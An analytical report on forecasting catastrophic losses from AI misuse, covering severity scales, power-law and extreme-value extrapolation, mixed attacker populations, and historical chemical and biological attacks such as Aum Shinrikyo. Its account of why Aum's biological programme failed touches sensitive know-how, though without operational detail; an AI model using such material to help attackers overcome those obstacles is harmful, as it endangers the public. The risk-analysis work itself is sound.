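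In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains that the tracker's language model first summarises the news reports and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The levels rank incidents within a category, so they don't put fraud and deaths on one scale. Mylius does not claim that a level 4 financial loss is as bad as a level 4 physical harm.

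His spot checks suggest that about 20% of ratings differ by one or two points from what a human would give. Errors of this size can distort the counts at the severe end of the scale. Suppose the invented register's four size ranges are levels 1 to 4, with 900, 90, 9 and 1 incidents, and the model rates 10% of incidents one level too high and 10% one level too low. Level 3 loses about two of its nine incidents but gains nine from level 2, so it appears to contain 16.

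The UK's National Risk Register puts different kinds of harm on one scale. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and score its effects on several dimensions, including deaths and economic cost. They then combine these scores into one overall impact score, as described in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The final levels run from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

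A scenario's overall rating depends heavily on how its scores are combined. The UK government's older *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3 methodology* took the mean of five scores, each between 0 and 5, so a scenario with a 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would have averaged 1. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the rating now depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so the same scenario should rate at or near the top.

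Even a well-designed scale only ranks incidents, so analysts cannot extrapolate from it as they would from a curve of dollar losses. If the size ranges in the invented register are again labeled levels 1 to 4, the number of incidents reaching each level falls tenfold at every step, which suggests that 0.1 a year will reach level 5. That is right if level 5 starts at $1 billion, but if it starts at $10 billion, the straight line in dollars gives 0.01, even though no incident's score has changed. The top level also has no upper limit, so an attack that killed 1,001 people and one that killed ten million could both be a 5.

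Severity levels are still useful if their boundaries are numbers. An analyst who knows that nine incidents each cost between $10 million and $100 million can place them on an exceedance curve without knowing the exact losses. The analyst should fit the curve to the dollar boundaries, not to the level numbers.

### Is a fraud campaign one event or a thousand?

Every method also needs a rule for what counts as one event. If a criminal network defrauds 1,000 people of $100,000 each, an analyst could enter the losses in the invented register as 1,000 events of $100,000 or one event of $100 million.

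| Harm of at least | Original register | With 1,000 separate frauds | With one campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001 |
| $1 million | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| $10 million | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| $100 million | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A line through the first and last points has α ≈ 1.10 if the frauds count as separate events and α ≈ 0.90 if they count as one campaign. Extending each line to $10 billion gives about 0.006 events a year in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Counting the frauds as one campaign therefore makes the estimate five times higher, although the network stole the same $100 million from the same people in both cases.

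SB 53 requires a "single incident" but does not define the term. Insurers face the same problem, because a policy may limit what they pay for each event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises them to consider specifying in their contracts what makes several losses count as one event, such as a common attacker or technical fault. The choice matters more when many companies depend on the same AI system. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could cause losses at thousands of companies.

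For misuse, a sensible rule is to combine losses that the same actors cause by the same method within a fixed period, such as a year. This suits an estimate of how much harm one group can do. A police force that wants to know how many victims will need help should count each fraud separately. In either case, the forecast must use the same rule as the data, and the analyst should choose the rule before seeing which one gives the higher estimate.

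Without such a rule, ordinary crime can look like a catastrophe. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 come close to California's $1 billion threshold, but they are spread across more than 22,000 complaints, presumably about many unconnected criminals.

### How conversion changes the exponent

Assigning the same price to every death does not change the slope of a curve of deaths, because an attack that kills ten times as many people still does ten times as much harm. But some people consider one disaster that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and an analyst can account for this by raising the number of deaths to a power b greater than 1.

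Suppose events with harm of at least x happen C × x^(−α) times a year, and the analyst converts x to y = x^b. An event reaches y on the new scale only if it reached y^(1/b) on the old one. The yearly count is therefore

C × (y^(1/b))^(−α) = C × y^(−α/b),

which means that the exponent changes from α to α/b.

Converting deaths to units of harm doesn't change the number of events, but an analyst who forgets to change the exponent will get the wrong forecast. In an invented example with α = 1, attacks that kill at least 100 people happen once a year, so attacks that kill at least 10,000 happen 0.01 times a year. With b = 1.5, 100 deaths become 1,000 units of harm and 10,000 deaths become 1,000,000, so the larger threshold is now 1,000 times the smaller one instead of 100 times. The correct exponent, 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67, still gives 0.01 a year, but the old exponent of 1 gives 0.001, which is ten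 times too low.

A scale can contain such a conversion without anyone intending it. Level 3 of the UK scale covers up to 200 deaths or costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In an earlier edition, level 5 covered more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*. From the top of level 3 to the bottom of level 5, deaths rise fivefold, from 200 to 1,000, while costs rise about tenfold, from £1 billion to £10 billion. If deaths and costs at the same level are equivalent, the price of a death doubles from £5 million to £10 million, and b is log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43. Converting a curve of deaths with α = 1 to pounds this way would give α ≈ 0.7. This is only an illustration, because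 the two editions may not be strictly comparable.

### Should anyone trade deaths against money?

Many people object to any exchange rate between deaths and money because a death can't be refunded like a fraud loss, and because they think no number of small thefts should outweigh a massacre. The VSL also depends on what people can afford, and HHS assumes that it rises in proportion to real income. If an analyst applied the same rule across countries, a death in a country with a tenth of the income would count for a tenth as much.

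The usual reply is that any single threshold for catastrophe already weighs money against lives. Someone who counts a $10 billion theft and an attack with 500 deaths as catastrophic, but nothing smaller of either kind, has implicitly equated the two. Refusing to put a monetary value on deaths does not avoid the problem. The Green Book points out that leaving the risk of death out of an appraisal treats safety as worth nothing.

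This reply is effective against anyone who wants a single total without an exchange rate. It is weaker against a rule like California's, which treats 51 deaths and a loss just over $1 billion alike for one legal purpose without implying that 25 deaths are as bad as a $500 million loss. A government dividing a budget between fraud prevention and biosecurity has to weigh deaths against money, but it can do so after seeing separate forecasts of each, so the analyst does not have to choose a dollar value for a death and build it into the curve.

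### Keeping the curves separate

The analyst plots incidents on two separate curves, one by dollars lost and the other by number of deaths. An incident that causes both kinds of harm goes on both curves. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a US method for comparing national risks, also uses separate measures for health, economic and environmental harm.

The curves can still be combined into one rate of catastrophes. Suppose the dollar curve gives 0.1 events a year above $1 billion, as in the invented register, and another invented curve gives 0.02 a year with more than 50 deaths. If half of those deadly events also cost more than $1 billion, the rate of events that pass at least one threshold is 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.11 a year. If the overlap is unknown, the rate is between 0.1 and 0.12. Neither calculation requires a dollar value for a death, but both leave out the incident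 with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage because it falls below both thresholds.

Separate curves are better when one kind of harm has far more data than another. If a register held 997 frauds and three deadly attacks, the frauds would almost entirely determine the slope of a merged curve, so a forecast of mass deaths from that curve would be based mostly on evidence about fraud. A separate curve for deaths would have only three points, which would make the lack of data obvious. Separate curves also make sense when different people commit the two kinds of attack, or when different measures would prevent them.

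A merged curve is more useful to an insurer that pays for every kind of loss from the same funds, or to a hospital where one attack can cause several kinds of harm. Anyone who merges the harms should repeat the calculation with at least the low and high HHS values, $6.6 million and $21.5 million per death. If the estimated rate of catastrophes changes severalfold between the two, the result depends too heavily on the dollar value assigned to a death, and the analyst should report the curves separately.

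## Can a curve fitted to recorded losses be extended past the largest one?

An exceedance curve drawn from data stops at the largest recorded loss. In the invented register, the forecast of 0.01 events a year at $10 billion depends on extending a straight line beyond $100 million to a loss 100 times as large. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with such extensions, and insurers, hydrologists and seismologists use it.

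### Why tails tend towards one family of shapes

Fraud losses, flood damage and deaths in war have very different distributions. Extreme value theory sets most of each distribution aside and studies only the *excesses*, the amounts by which the largest losses pass a high threshold u. For most distributions that statisticians use, the excesses get closer to one family of shapes as u rises. This family is the *generalised Pareto distribution*, and *High-dimensional peaks-over-threshold inference* (2016) gives its formula. If a loss is above u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than y is about

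(1 + ξ × y ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of the excesses and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the chance falls as y^(−1/ξ) when y is large, which is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and very large losses are extremely rare. If ξ is negative, the chance reaches zero at a finite point, so there is a largest possible loss.

The formula gives the register's straight line when u = $10 million, σ = $10 million and ξ = 1. A loss of $10 billion exceeds the threshold by $9,990 million, so the chance that an incident above the threshold causes a loss at least that large is 1 ÷ (1 + 999), or 1 in 1,000. With ten incidents a year above the threshold, the expected number of such losses is 0.01 a year, as before.

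The generalised Pareto family is used because it has a property called *threshold stability*. If the excesses over $10 million follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over $50 million, with the same ξ and a different σ. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) notes that no other family has this property. So if the shape of the excesses settles as the threshold rises, it must settle into a generalised Pareto, because raising the threshold further would no longer change it.

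The theorem holds in the limit and does not determine how high the threshold must be. It also assumes that every loss comes from the same distribution.

### Estimating α from the largest losses

For a power-law tail, the best-known way to estimate α is the *Hill estimator*, from 1975. The analyst divides each of the k losses above the threshold by u and takes natural logarithms. The average of the logarithms estimates ξ, and its reciprocal estimates α:

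α ≈ k ÷ (ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u))

Estimating α requires individual losses, which the register does not list. Suppose its ten incidents above $10 million cost $11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 22, 29, 40, 70 and 250 million. The natural logarithms of these losses, each divided by $10 million, add up to 9.94, so α ≈ 10/9.94 ≈ 1.01. The largest loss accounts for about a third of that sum. If it had been $2.5 billion, α would have been 0.82 and the estimated rate at $10 billion would have risen from about 0.01 to 0.035 a year.

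The standard error of the estimate is about α ÷ √k, which is 0.32 for ten incidents with α = 1. A range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate covers roughly 95% of the sampling uncertainty. The next table gives this range for three thresholds in the register, each with α = 1.

| Incidents used (invented) | Number | Standard error of α | Range of α | Rate of events of at least $10 billion |
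|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10 million | 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 to 1.63 | 0.8 a year to one in about 8,000 years |
| At least $1 million | 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.06 a year to one in about 630 years |
| At least $100,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.02 a year to one in about 200 years |

The first range is almost useless because it runs from a catastrophe nearly every year to one every 8,000 years. In general, the rate is uncertain by a factor of R^(2α/√k) in each direction, where R is the target divided by the threshold. Reducing that factor to two with a threshold of $10 million would take about 400 incidents, or 40 years of data at the register's rate.

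### Sampling error and model error

Using all 1,000 incidents narrows the estimated rate of catastrophes to between 0.005 and 0.02 a year, but the calculation assumes that one power law holds from $100,000 to $10 billion. Nine-tenths of the incidents cost less than $1 million, so the estimate depends mainly on small ones.

The standard error measures only *sampling error*, which arises because an analyst has a limited number of incidents. It leaves out *model error*, which comes from assuming the wrong shape for the curve. Suppose the true curve is the register's line multiplied by e^(−x/$1 billion), which bends it downward as losses approach $1 billion. The expected yearly counts would then be as follows.

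| Harm of at least | Straight line | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 100 | 99.9 |
| $10 million | 10 | 9.9 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.9 |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | 0.00000045 |

No analyst could use a year of incidents to distinguish these curves. One gives a $10 billion event every century, and the other gives one every 2.2 million years, which is far outside the narrow range in the first table. More small incidents would narrow that range further without making it more likely to contain the true value.

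Raising the threshold leaves fewer losses to fit, but lowering it brings in losses that don't belong to the tail. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) describes the usual aids for choosing a threshold. One is the *Hill plot*, which shows how the estimate changes as the analyst includes more losses. The analyst looks for a stretch where the estimate is stable, though the plot is often hard to read. Another is a plot of the average excess against the threshold, which should be a straight line wherever the generalised Pareto form fits. Both methods check the fit within the data and can't detect a bend beyond the largest loss.

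*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) notes that the Hill estimator has a smaller variance than a maximum likelihood fit of the full generalised Pareto form, but works only for positive ξ. It therefore returns a power law even if losses have an upper limit. Fitting the full form allows for a limit, but when ξ = 1 its standard error is twice the Hill estimator's. With ten incidents, ξ could then be anywhere from about −0.3, which would mean that losses have an upper limit, to 2.3, which would mean a much heavier tail than the register's.

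### Terrorist attacks

Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard made the most careful published extrapolation of this kind for deliberate attacks in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. It fits a power law with α = 1.4 ± 0.1 to attacks that killed at least ten people, where α describes the number of events at or above each size. The paper gives the exponent as 2.4 because it describes the density of events at each size, and the density exponent is always one higher. Using 2.4 in place of 1.4 would make an event 100 times larger look 100 times too rare.

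To estimate how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack, which caused 2,749 deaths, from the data. They then drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from the remaining attacks and fitted a tail to each. The spread of the results shows the sampling error. They repeated this with two other tails, the lognormal and the stretched exponential, both of which eventually fall faster than any power law.

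| Tail model | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish the power law from the other two, but the estimates differ only about threefold, which is good agreement for such a rare event. The paper concludes that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier.

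The models agreed partly because they didn't have to extrapolate far. The largest remaining attack, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, and the models had to extend to less than six times that number. The register's forecast has to extend to 40 times its largest loss, if that loss was $250 million, and curves that nearly coincide at six times the largest recorded value can be far apart at 40 times.

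The fit to one subgroup also conflicts with the fits to the full record. International attacks make up 12% of the database, yet a curve fitted to them alone gives a 48% chance that they would include one as large as September 11. That is higher than all four central estimates in the table, but a subgroup cannot be more likely than the full record to contain such an attack. At least one of the fits must be wrong, perhaps because the full record mixes groups with different tails.

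Forecasts are also uncertain because the number of future attacks is unknown. The yearly number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. For 2012–2021, the three models gave a 4–12% chance of another attack this large if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were about 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. The assumed number of attacks affected the estimate more than the choice of tail model.

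### Data breaches and cyber losses

Cyber incidents are closer to AI misuse, and most studies find heavier tails for them than for terrorism. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 stolen records, the sizes of these events followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was similar for businesses, universities, governments and hospitals, and it held steady while the number of events grew explosively until 2006.

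One suggested reason for the heavy tail in data breach sizes is that once intruders are inside an organisation, stealing a million records takes little more effort than stealing a few. The size of a breach then depends mainly on how much data the victim holds, and the sizes of organisations follow a power law. This is a good argument for extending a curve fitted to data thefts, but a much weaker one for weapons, where causing more deaths may require skills and materials that a smaller attack does not.

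In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) fitted a larger dataset of 619 breaches, each of more than 50,000 records, and found instead that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. A breach 100 times larger is about 14 times rarer at the 2007 value, but only about five times rarer at the 2015 value. They had to leave out almost 40% of the recorded breaches because their sizes were unknown.

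An α fitted to stolen records may not hold for dollar losses, because some evidence suggests that the cost per record falls as breaches get bigger. If cost grew as the number of records to the power 0.8 (an invented figure), the conversion rule from the previous section would turn an α of 0.7 for records into about 0.88 for dollars. Studies of financial losses also disagree about α. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites work that puts it at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, while *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds a value between 1 and 2. Selection may explain some of the disagreement. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 cyber events but could use only 3,792, because the rest lacked a recorded loss or details of the company.

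Henderson and colleagues fitted a power law to multi-victim insurance claims and found α = 0.74. (One equation in the paper prints the density exponent, 1.74, but its answer is correct for 0.74.) The power law passed their test of fit. A lognormal and a power law with a bend fitted slightly better, though not significantly, but the researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

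The paper's average return period of 206 years for an event 100 times the largest in its data is also easy to misread, because it averages 10,000 refitted curves and is dominated by those with very long return periods. If two equally plausible curves gave 50 and 950 years, the average return period would be 500 years, but the average rate would be one event every 95 years. Averaging the rates is the right way to get a yearly probability. The fitted line itself gives only about 127 years when extended from the paper's 4.2-year return period for an event as large as the largest recorded.

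### Infinite means

Most of these cyber exponents are below 1, which means that each tenfold range of harm adds more to the expected loss than the range below it. When α = 0.7, it adds about twice as much, whereas at α = 1 every range adds the same amount. With an exponent below 1, the expected loss grows without limit as the curve extends to larger harms, which statisticians call having an *infinite mean*.

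The average of the recorded losses never stabilizes. It jumps whenever a new record loss occurs, and any average taken before then is too low. Maillart and Sornette calculate that with α = 0.7, total losses grow as time to the power 1.4, even if the number of events per year stays constant. Doubling the period of observation would therefore multiply the total by about 2.7, and people could conclude that attacks were getting worse when nothing had changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that when one loss can exceed all the others combined, selling more insurance policies adds to the risk of catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

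Data can seldom establish that a mean is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites an analysis of over 40,000 operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures, in eight lines of business. The estimated tail exponent was below 1, which implies an infinite mean, in six of the eight lines, but it was significantly below 1 in only two.

No real loss can be infinite, because the world contains limited wealth and a limited number of people. An infinite mean in a fitted curve should instead be read as a sign that the expected loss depends on the largest loss the curve allows. With α = 0.7 and losses starting at $100,000, raising that maximum from $10 billion to $100 trillion would multiply the expected loss about 16 times, even though the recorded incidents stayed the same.

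### Caps on the largest loss

*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) describes two ways to end a curve. *Truncation* cuts it off at a maximum, such as the value of all the buildings in an area. *Tempering* bends it down gradually, as in the earlier example. For German flood losses between 1980 and 2013, the largest 15 yearly totals fell below the straight line, and the fitted maximum was 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings.

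The curve for attacks can bend in a similar way if people react while an attack is happening. Henderson and colleagues mention the NotPetya attack of 2017, when companies that had not yet been infected switched off their computers as news spread. They give this kind of reaction as a reason their estimates may be too pessimistic.

For war deaths, the cap is the world's population. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail was so heavy that the mean at first looked infinite. They dealt with this by stretching the scale so that the cap moved to infinity. If L is the smallest number of deaths included and H the largest possible, y deaths become

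z = L − H × ln((H − y) ÷ (H − L))

Stretching the data hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. With a population of 8 billion, 10 million deaths stay at about 10 million, but 4 billion become about 5.5 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fitted an uncapped tail to the stretched data and converted the result back. The resulting mean was finite and at least 1.5 times the average death toll of the recorded wars. The historical average understates the expected number of deaths because the record happens not to include the very worst wars the curve allows.

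A cap like the world's population makes the mean finite but has little effect on the rate of $10 billion events, which are far below it. A cap below $10 billion would rule them out. Ordinary voice-cloning fraud may well have such a cap, since few victims could transfer close to that much, but the register has too few large losses to locate it.

Estimating a maximum from the largest recorded events is risky. Wheatley and colleagues found strong statistical evidence for a maximum of about 200 million records per breach, which they expected to grow by half in five years. In 2017, Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all three billion of its accounts, ten times the maximum they had forecast for 2020.

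### Outliers from a separate mechanism

An event can also be much larger than the curve predicts. Sornette calls such events *dragon kings* when they come from a mechanism that does not operate in smaller events. A curve fitted to the smaller events would then underestimate how often dragon kings happen, however many smaller events it included.

Clauset and Woodard test for outliers by estimating the probability that the record would contain an event at least as large as the one observed. They suggest calling the event statistically unlikely if that probability is below about 1%. The test can only be used after a catastrophe has happened. It also has little power with one event, because a surprising result could come from bad luck, a wrong exponent or a separate mechanism.

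Clauset and Woodard (2014) argue in their *Rejoinder* to critics that the smooth distribution of terrorist attacks supports using small events to estimate large ones. If unusual causes produced the largest attacks, one might expect a gap or a bump in the curve. This argument has some force for terrorism, where the record includes attacks with hundreds of deaths and one with thousands. It is much weaker for AI misuse, because the curve would also be smooth up to $100 million if a separate mechanism for larger losses existed but had not yet produced its first event.

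### Curves for AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published a tail fitted to losses from AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, but it doesn't estimate a tail exponent. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 44,940 severity ratings from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, but the ratings are ranks rather than amounts, so they can't be used to estimate the exponent either.

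Some work tries to derive the tail from theory. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers a quantity that varies at random, such as the intensity of attempts to break a model's safeguards. The loss is zero until this quantity passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps into a harmful state. Perrier examines when this produces a power law.

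Whether jumps in AI behaviour produce heavy-tailed losses depends on how the loss changes with d, the distance beyond the critical value. If the loss grows as d^r, a large loss requires a large d. The losses then have a power-law tail only if d already has one, so the heavy tail comes from an assumption about the distribution of d. If the loss is instead greatest just past the critical value and falls as d^(−r), a loss above y requires d to be less than y^(−1/r). The chance of that is roughly proportional to y^(−1/r), so α = 1/r for any distribution of d with a positive density just above the critical value. Perrier's theorem requires the distance to shrink as the loss grows, as in the second case, but in the formula he derives the distance grows with the loss, as in the first. The paper therefore doesn't establish that jumps in AI behaviour generally produce heavy tails, and it has no data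 to test this.

Its model also gives a reason to doubt extrapolation. If misuse causes no loss until it passes a critical point, years of harmless attempts provide no direct information about how bad the first successful one will be.

A second paper by Perrier, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), borrows a curve from a similar technology with better records. Its example starts with failures of ordinary warehouse machinery, then adds a small probability ε that a failure of an AI-driven robot comes from a generalised Pareto tail instead. Experts choose ε and the tail's shape parameter ξ until enough data arrive to correct them. This makes the source of the numbers clear, but it also means that the estimate for extreme failures is expert opinion.

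### Adding scenarios to a fitted curve

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic use of judgement. In their compound Poisson model, observed, imagined and unimagined events can each have their own rate and distribution of losses. The rates of independent groups add up, so the total rate of losses above x is

λ₁ × (1 − G₁(x)) + λ₂ × (1 − G₂(x)) + λ₃ × (1 − G₃(x))

A curve fitted to incidents estimates only the first term. Scenario writers and underwriters estimate the second, and each new scenario moves a possible catastrophe from the third group into the second. As an invented example, suppose the register's curve gives 0.01 events a year of at least $10 billion, and underwriters assign rates of 0.002 and 0.001 to two scenarios unlike anything in the register. Adding these rates raises the estimate to 0.013 events a year. Adding a scenario that is only a larger version of a recorded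 fraud would count the same risk twice, because the fitted curve already covers it.

Malavasi and colleagues note that the international Basel II rules required banks that modelled their own operational losses to use scenario analysis alongside internal and external data. Those banks had thousands of losses to compare with their scenarios, but underwriters of AI catastrophes would have almost nothing to calibrate against. Carpenter and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the underwriters independent of the people who write the scenarios. They also want each scenario to detail what would cause the harm and what might limit it, so that a vivid but implausible story does not receive too high a probability. The third term remains unknown, so even an estimate based on a thorough set of scenarios leaves out whatever nobody has thought of.

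## Do fraudsters, hackers and mass-casualty attackers belong on one curve?

The forecast from the invented register assumes that one population of actors produces every event. If the people who would cause a catastrophe are not the ones committing fraud, and have different aims, counts of fraud may provide almost no information about them.

### Adding up several populations

A *mixture* is a set of events from two or more distinct populations of actors or causes. Each of the k populations has its own λ and G, and their yearly rates of losses above x add up, as they did for recorded events and scenarios:

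N(x) = λ₁ × (1 − G₁(x)) + λ₂ × (1 − G₂(x)) + … + λₖ × (1 − Gₖ(x))

Suppose criminals seeking money cause all 1,000 incidents in the register, and a second group causes only $10 billion events, one every 50 years on average.

| Harm of at least | Criminals, per year | Second group, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000.02 |
| $10 million | 10 | 0.02 | 10.02 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
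| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The true rate at $10 billion is three times the forecast. But the chance that the second group does nothing is e^(−0.02), or 98%, in a given year and 82% over ten years. In either case, the register looks exactly as it would if the group did not exist. More data on fraud would not help, since an analyst with records of a million frauds could estimate α to three decimal places and still forecast 0.01.

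A rare population can also dominate the tail when its smaller events are on record. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 incidents come from a population with α = 1.2 and the other ten from one with α = 0.6. Each year, the first population causes about 0.001 events of at least $10 billion and the second causes 0.01, or about 91% of the total. A single power law fitted to all 1,000 incidents would have α ≈ 1.19 and give about 0.0011 such events a year, a tenth of the true total.

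Hydrologists have the same problem, because rivers flood for different reasons. USGS's *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies* explains that the standard American methods generally assume that similar processes produce each year's largest flood, but floods from snowmelt, rain and hurricanes can behave differently. Murphy (2001), in *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis*, found that a single curve underestimated floods from tropical cyclones at places in Massachusetts with little data.

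Separating events by cause often makes little difference. *Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis* compared fitting one curve to all floods with fitting a separate curve for each cause. It used 43 river gauges in the western United States, where some floods come from atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain). The curves were similar at 34 gauges and notably different in the upper tail at nine. Separation also tended to widen the uncertainty in the tails, since each group had fewer floods. But the researchers had plenty of both kinds of flood to compare, with at least 25 years at every gauge in which an atmospheric river caused the year's largest flood, whereas the record of AI misuse contains no mass-casualty attacks.

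A closer parallel is the 1903 flood that devastated Heppner, Oregon. Smith (2015), in *Strange Floods*, calls it arguably the strangest flood in American history. Severe mountain thunderstorms cause the most extreme floods in some regions, and ordinary flood records describe those storms very poorly.

### What each population wants

The following table is a rough guide to four populations that might misuse AI. Real groups can fit more than one row.

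| Population | Motive | Resources | Usual targets | Preferred scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit seekers | Money | Often small groups with cheap or stolen tools | People and companies that can pay | Many moderate losses |
| State services | Intelligence, or an advantage over a rival | Trained staff, money and time | Governments, defence firms, infrastructure | Usually small enough to stay hidden, but possibly large in a war |
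| Political extremists | Attention, revenge or a political result | Usually modest | Opponents and symbolic places | Enough to achieve the aim without losing supporters |
| Would-be mass killers | Death on a large scale | Usually modest, with rare exceptions | The public | As large as possible |

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives examples of the first two. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to make the company pay. Russian-linked spies in the same report took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so the owners would not notice. A spectacular disaster would have ruined both operations, because the extortionists needed their victim to stay in business and the spies needed to go unnoticed.

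Attackers' preferences affect the shape of each group's curve. Profit seekers have reasons to stop well short of a catastrophe, so their curve may bend downwards before it reaches that level of harm. Would-be mass killers lack those reasons, and their record may consist mostly of failures that harmed nobody, with an occasional very large event. The failures would not appear on a curve of harm.

### Past chemical and biological attacks

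The best-known chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups did not involve AI, but they are the closest thing to a record of the fourth population. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, which also reviews earlier attacks, reports that terrorists used chemical, biological or radiological weapons in 0.2% of attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2019.

| Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Others injured or ill |
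|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | Rajneeshees | 0 | 751 |
| Attempts with botulinum toxin and anthrax, Japan, 1990–1993 | Aum Shinrikyo | 0 | Apparently 0 |
| Nerve agent in Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | At least 7 | About 500 |
| Nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 | More than 5,500 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | One scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | 17 |

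The Tokyo figures come from Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The five rows add up to about 25 deaths, a twentieth of the toll of the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar.

*How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* describes how the Rajneeshees, a religious cult, spread salmonella in restaurants and shops to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. They used a germ that seldom kills, and they lost the election. By motive, they belong with the political extremists, although a register of biological attacks would list them beside Aum Shinrikyo.

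Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with imprisoned members, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses that research to explain why the cult's biological programme failed. Aum began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, then promised that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided to cause it. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and had members with medical and scientific training.

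Even so, Aum's germs and toxins appear to have hurt nobody. The most likely explanation is that the group never obtained a dangerous strain, but Bleek thinks a dangerous strain would not have been enough, because the scientists lacked practical experience with bacteria and their production and dispersal methods were crude. He attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further.

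The authorities also missed the failed attacks. Nobody noticed the botulinum attempts in 1990. In 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell during an anthrax attempt, and police took samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack two years later. An incident register from the time would have shown no harm and probably no events, although a large group was repeatedly trying to kill thousands of people.

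The anthrax letters did contain a dangerous strain, but they went to only a few journalists and politicians. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent them, but he died before the case could be tried. If the FBI is right, the attacker in the table with the most relevant skill chose a narrow target, while the group that most wanted mass death could not make its biological weapons work.

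This record is a poor guide to the harm such people could do with better help. Aum's death toll was limited by its abilities, whereas an extortionist's takings also depend on his choices. If AI gave a group like Aum the skills it lacked, its future attacks would not follow the curve of its past ones.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, the study of deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, also fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon. Chemical and biological attacks had a 2.3% chance of producing an event as deadly as September 11 in that period, with a 90% interval of 0–8.5%, compared with 37% for explosives. Chemical and biological attacks have a heavy tail, but they were too rare for it to matter much. The chance of an attack that large with any weapon was 56%, compared with 35% from a single power law. Separating the weapons therefore raised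 the estimate by more than half, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap, so the study does not establish that pooling the weapons caused an underestimate. The calculation also does not account for who carried out each attack.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

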